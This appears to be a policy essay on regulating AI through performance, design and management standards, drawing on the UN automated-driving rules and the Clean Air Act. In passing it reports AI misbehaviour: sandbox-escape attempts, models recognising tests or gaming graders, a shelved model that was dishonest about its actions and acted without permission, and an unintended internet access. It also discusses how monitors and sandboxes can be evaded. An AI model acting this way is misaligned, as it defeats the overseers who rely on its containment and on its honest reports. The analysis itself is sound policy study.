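In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They cover systems that do all the driving in stated conditions, including some that prompt a person to take over when those conditions end. They exclude driver assistance that a person has to supervise.

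UN rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, with evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It must also have audited procedures for managing safety, record relevant data in the vehicle, and monitor how the system performs after release (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

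These rules are performance standards with few fixed tests. According to a report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the rules, calls them technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

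Some participants in earlier discussions wanted more control over the type of AI. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, said in 2022 it preferred narrow AI and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. When the carmakers' association asked why, the FIA replied that this was a conservative position, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Canada's representative later said technology-neutral requirements were preferable, and the final rules follow that approach.

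A technology-neutral rule can still make one design easier to defend. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends evaluating separate driving functions, including locating the car, understanding the scene and planning a path, as well as the car's overall behaviour. Waymo can test at least some of these functions by examining what its system's components pass to each other. A company with a single network would have to add readable outputs or find another way to test each function. But the report's proposal is only a recommendation, and the UN rules don't require a separate module for each function.

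The UN rules were not yet in force in December 2026. UN News had expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, but a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

It will then bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members and Japan. The United States and China belong to a parallel agreement, under which each country decides whether to adopt a non-binding version. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) asked Americans whether the draft was feasible and how it might affect innovation. As of May, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. China published its own mandatory standard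 in July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Did regulators favour components or narrow tasks?

Regulators have favoured narrow tasks much more consistently than component-based designs. An eye-disease program is designed to detect a named disease, and a driverless car may operate only in stated conditions. These limits define what the company has to test and what the regulator has to approve. They also exclude systems such as general chatbots, unless the developer seeks approval for a particular use.

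The case for component-based designs is strongest in aviation, because developers of critical software have to trace each function to its requirements. In medicine, how well a product performs its task seems to matter much more than whether it uses one network or several. For road vehicles, separate components can help a company write its safety case, but the UN rules allow any design that meets the standard.

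Even in aviation, it's hard to tell how much regulation shaped the design. Engineers divided aircraft software into parts long before neural networks were good enough to replace them, and they would probably want to find faults even if no regulator required it. Medical companies have commercial reasons to build narrow products, since hospitals buy software for particular jobs and the labelled images often cover only one disease. Waymo chose its components partly for speed and accuracy.

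Lists of approved products also leave out the designs that companies never submitted. If a company expects a regulator to reject a language model that gives medical advice, it may not apply, and there will be no refusal to count. There will also be none if the company can't make the product work. To tell these two reasons apart, researchers would need companies' records of which designs they abandoned and why, or two products that differed mainly in design and were submitted to the same regulator.

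## Which designs would developers choose under each form of the rule?

Nobody has applied a rule like Russell's to a large learned model, so the best way to predict how developers would respond is to compare what each option would cost them. They could rebuild their systems from components, but they could also add post-hoc explanations, test more, attach filters and monitors, pay for interpretability research, sell narrower products or leave the market. Most would probably choose the cheapest option that the regulator accepted.

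Take a general office agent built on a large language model. It reads and sends mail, edits shared documents, searches the web and pays invoices. Suppose it brings in $500 million a year, and that its developer looks only one year ahead. For each option, the developer adds up

total cost = cost of the change + lost sales + expected penalties

A filter costs $5 million and loses 1% of sales, or another $5 million. Rebuilding the agent from components costs $300 million and loses 30% of sales, or another $150 million, because the new version can do less. The filter is $440 million cheaper, so the developer will prefer it unless it expects the filter to lead to more than that in penalties. At $10 million per violation, that means more than 44 detected violations.

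If the rebuilt agent lost more than 40% of sales, rebuilding would cost more than withdrawing the product. These figures are invented, but they show that a rule leads to redesign only if it excludes the cheap options and the redesigned product is still worth selling.

### Four versions of the duty

| Duty | Cheapest ways to comply | Likeliest response | Effect on the office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
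| Explain individual decisions | Post-hoc explanations and logs | The same | It records its steps and writes reasons |
| Keep a failure rate below a limit | More testing and training, filters, monitors | Filters and monitors around a retrained model | A monitor can stop it in the middle of a task |
| Give a causal account before release | A partial interpretability report, narrower products, withdrawal | A partial report if the regulator accepts one, otherwise withdrawal | Little change, or no general agent at all |
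| Prove that named behaviours cannot occur | Proved checks, narrower products, withdrawal | Proved checks where a program can recognise the behaviour | Checks on mail, payments and files, and limits on free text |

If the agent refuses to pay a supplier's invoice and the law entitles the supplier to reasons, the developer can have the model write them and keep a log of the documents the agent opened. Some lenders similarly calculate reasons after their model has made a decision. A regulator could make this harder by testing whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. If the stated reason is a missing order number, an inspector could add the number and run the agent again to see whether it pays. A developer whose agent often failed this test might still have the model read invoices but use a short list of payment rules to decide whether to pay them, which could be done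 without changing the rest of the agent.

With a limit on failures, the developer can change the model or what surrounds it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model, in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. If a sandbox stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the rate of successful escapes would be

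0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 per million runs. The developer could reduce this to 1.5 per million by making attempts ten times rarer or by making the sandbox ten times harder to escape from. Improving the sandbox is probably easier, because engineers designed it and know how it works. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Once a model has found a hole, it may get through every time.

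Developers would also test more, though tests might miss problems that appear only in long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved when staff began using it, in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task. OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. David Robinson, the safety lead who resigned, argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures".

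If developers had a duty to give a causal account, their response would depend on how complete the account had to be. If a partial one were enough, they could submit the interpretability research they already do. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This analysis could be useful to a regulator, but it is much less than an account of how a model works.

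If the account had to cover everything the office agent might do, no developer could supply it today. Rebuilding the agent from components wouldn't help much, because one component would still have to understand ordinary mail, and only large language models do this well. The developer would have to withdraw the agent or replace it with narrow tools, such as an invoice reader small enough for people to understand.

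Legislators might not insist on such a strict rule for long. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. He complained in his filing that OpenAI provides a service "without fully knowing how it works", according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But he wanted the halt to last only until third parties had approved the product's guardrails, which OpenAI could presumably add without learning how the model works.

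A duty to prove that named behaviours can't occur gives developers the strongest reason to add designed components. For payments, the developer could write a short program that releases money only if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount matches an order, prove the program correct, and give the model no other access to the bank account. A ban on defamation is harder to meet, because no program can reliably recognise defamation. The developer could restrict the agent's outgoing mail to approved templates, which would make the agent much less useful, or stop selling the agent for writing mail.

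The World Economic Forum article calls for compliance to require more than an output filter, so it isn't clear whether the payment check would be enough. The check is a filter, but it gives a stronger guarantee than the testing and monitoring the article suggests.

### Rules about results, designs and management

All four versions are performance standards in form, because they leave the design to the developer. A design standard might require that a separate rule-based program approve every payment.

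Legislatures can also set a management-based standard, which requires a company to identify its risks, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. American meat-processing plants have worked under such rules since the late 1990s. Each plant identifies the steps where contamination could happen, sets a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it met the limit. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that this approach suits problems where the regulator can't easily measure the result or prescribe one method for every company.

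Much of AI safety is like this, and the current rules on the largest models are mostly management-based, so companies can comply largely by documenting what they do. OpenAI (2026) responded to California's law and the EU's code of practice by publishing a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its existing practices match the new requirements. By 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies cover evaluating severe risks, protecting the company's information, safeguarding its products and holding people accountable, all of which a company can do with any type of model.

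*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a tougher version. The US government would set minimum standards for these policies, then check whether each developer follows its policy and whether the policy is good enough. The government could set the minimum above what any company has shown to be feasible. If a developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the government could also require it of everyone at the next review. This would spread good methods, but a developer might be reluctant to demonstrate an expensive one. ARI bases its standards on what models can do and how companies behave, so a developer would gain nothing from using components unless they made its system safer.

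### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, is the fullest statement of what a leading developer thinks its evidence should contain. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

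The evidence would cover three kinds of safeguard:

- *Alignment training* aims to make the model behave as its developer intends. People and AI agents look for training tasks that reward cheating and correct them, and the developer tracks whether the model recognises tests.
- *Containment* keeps the model inside its sandbox. The developer uses partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and find gaps.
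- *Monitoring* looks for misbehaviour while the model runs. An urgent alert goes to a person on call, and the run stops automatically if nobody responds in time.

The guidelines also set out a management process, which Bu Shuqing describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then carry out a review, and any of them can veto the training run.

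None of these safeguards requires a new architecture. The guidelines come closest to a causal account in their advice on serious incidents, which is to investigate the cause with experiments such as removing one element of the training to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. Researchers might find a faulty training task this way without explaining the network's calculations.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). But safety cases normally concern deployment (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), so a regulator deciding whether to approve the office agent would need a separate safety case.

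OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from training to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live internet access. OpenAI has also built a control that stops research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to add its own.

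OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases. It has shelved at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions and tended to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model rather than redesign it. It made that choice under its own rules, and a strict law might have led to a different one.

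Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This matters for a limit on failure rates, because a good sandbox can make a badly behaved model look safe if the regulator counts only successful escapes.

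### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In 1970, the US Congress set car makers emissions targets that they didn't yet know how to meet. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required 1975 model-year cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 cars, and 1976 cars to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. The maximum fine was $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

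The industry missed the original dates. Car makers asked for another year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused. A federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted the extension but set weaker interim limits. More delays followed during the energy crisis and later in the decade.

| Pollutant | Target, in grams per mile | Original model year | When the target took effect |
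|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with some exemptions |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | From 1994, after a weaker limit of 1.0 in 1981 |

Even the interim limits were strict enough to change cars. Most 1975 models had a catalytic converter, a container in the exhaust pipe with a thin coating of metals such as platinum. As exhaust gas flows over the metal, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen. For carbon monoxide, the reaction is

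2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

The converter cleaned up the exhaust after the engine had produced it, so car makers could keep their existing engines largely as they were.

Honda redesigned the engine instead. It used a small extra chamber to ignite a thinner mixture of fuel and air, which burned more cleanly. In EPA tests in 1972, the engine met the original 1975 targets without a converter. The big American companies mostly chose converters, which fitted the engines they already made. The law allowed a redesign, and Honda sold one, but adding a converter became the usual solution.

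The converter later required changes to the fuel and the engine. Lead damages a converter, so the EPA made large petrol stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. To reduce nitrogen oxides as well, car makers adopted a newer converter that works properly only when the engine takes in about 14.7 kilograms of air per kilogram of petrol. They added an oxygen sensor and a computer to keep the mixture close to that ratio.

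Adding a monitor may similarly change how developers train a model, even though the network inside stays a black box. A program that reads a model's chain of thought is useful only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to show that reasoning to automated graders during training, since a model could learn to write reasoning that earns a high grade.

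### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The Clean Air Act worked partly because the EPA could measure the result. The agency ran a car on rollers through a standard driving cycle, collected the exhaust and measured the grams of each pollutant in it. A regulator could count some of the office agent's failures, such as payments to suppliers who aren't on the list, just as objectively.

No similar unit exists for how dangerous a model is. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*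 (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published about its own models.

Companies can also cheat on a well-defined test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, and a regulator who caught this would find nobody who had programmed it to do so.

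The catalytic converter worked because all the exhaust left through one pipe. The office agent's payments can go through a single check too. But harmful advice comes out as ordinary text, and a capable agent may find a way out nobody has noticed. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured service for looking up web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

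Engineers already had part of the technology in 1970. Eugene Houdry had developed a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, though leaded petrol ruined it. Outside suppliers had also pushed car makers to move faster. In 1964 California approved four pollution-control devices from independent companies, which made controls compulsory on 1966 cars. The car makers had said they needed until 1967, but they produced their own controls in time for the earlier date.

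Sandboxes, monitors and permission checks likewise give AI developers a starting point for meeting rules about actions, but developers have no such starting point for a rule requiring a full causal account. An outside company would also struggle to prove that a better method works on a leading model unless the model's developer gave it access.

The threat of punishment also has to be believable. David Gerard and Lester Lave, in a 2005 study of the Clean Air Act, concluded that the EPA's credibility as an enforcer was vital to getting car makers to invest in research. Yet the government kept granting delays, partly because shutting down the car industry would have been costly. Governments that see advanced AI as important to national security may be even more willing to delay. A few years' delay was tolerable for air pollution because every cleaner car still helped, but with a red line on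 biological weapons, one disaster during the delay could outweigh everything the rule later achieved.

### Calling one model a set of components

A design standard would reward developers for relabelling what they already sell. The office agent's developer could draw a diagram with separate mail, payment and planning modules, and an inspector who checked only the diagram would classify the agent as component-based, even though all three modules send different prompts to the same language model.

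The regulator could require each component to have a stated function, a defined interface and its own test. An inspector could also swap the payment module for another program with the same function and see whether the rest of the agent still works. These checks would catch the crudest attempts to relabel a product as modular. They would hardly be necessary under a performance standard, because calling a product modular would not help the developer comply.

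### Moving abroad

A developer might move to another country to avoid strict AI regulation, but whether this works depends on what the rule covers. The Clean Air Act applied to imported cars as well as American ones, so Honda had to meet the same limits as General Motors. A rule about selling the office agent in the United States would similarly apply wherever the developer had trained the model, and the developer could avoid it only by giving up American customers.

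A rule about training is easier to escape, because the developer can train the model in another country and use it there privately. A sales rule also does little about models that people can download, or about a disaster abroad that crosses borders. OpenAI proposes international standards, which it says would avoid a patchwork of national rules, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Common standards would also let a company be more cautious without falling behind its competitors. But countries would first have to agree on them and enforce them.

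### Rules that small companies can't afford

Many compliance costs aren't proportional to a company's size. If a safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half for one that earns $40 million, so the large company might even welcome the rule.

OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, as its head of global affairs explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body in early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. A company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its rivals, so their support doesn't show that the rules are bad. But agreements among large companies deserve some scrutiny. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

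The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. ARI's rules would apply only to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups. They would also exempt a small company with a specialised model for designing viruses, although its model might be more dangerous than many general ones.

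Standards could also favour the large companies' technology. Suppose a rule required every developer to monitor its model's chain of thought. A small company selling a component-based system with no chain of thought could not comply, even if its system were easier to predict. OpenAI proposes that common standards cover different technical approaches, according to InfoCom. A regulator could do this by specifying the required result and letting each company choose what evidence to provide.

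### Fixing a method in law

If Congress had ordered every car maker to copy Honda's engine in 1972, it might have delayed the better catalytic converters that followed. Honda later added converters to its own cars. A law that requires component-based AI could similarly delay the use of a safer way to train a single large network, if someone finds one.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and probably make the rules more specific as regulators learn more. However, broad principles are harder to enforce, and Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Their approach therefore depends on regulators with enough expertise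 to reject a weak safety case. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule, and ARI's plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Some design rules carry little of this risk. A law could require the office agent's payment check and stop control to run outside the language model, where the model can't alter them. Developers could still replace the model with any other design, including one nobody has thought of yet.
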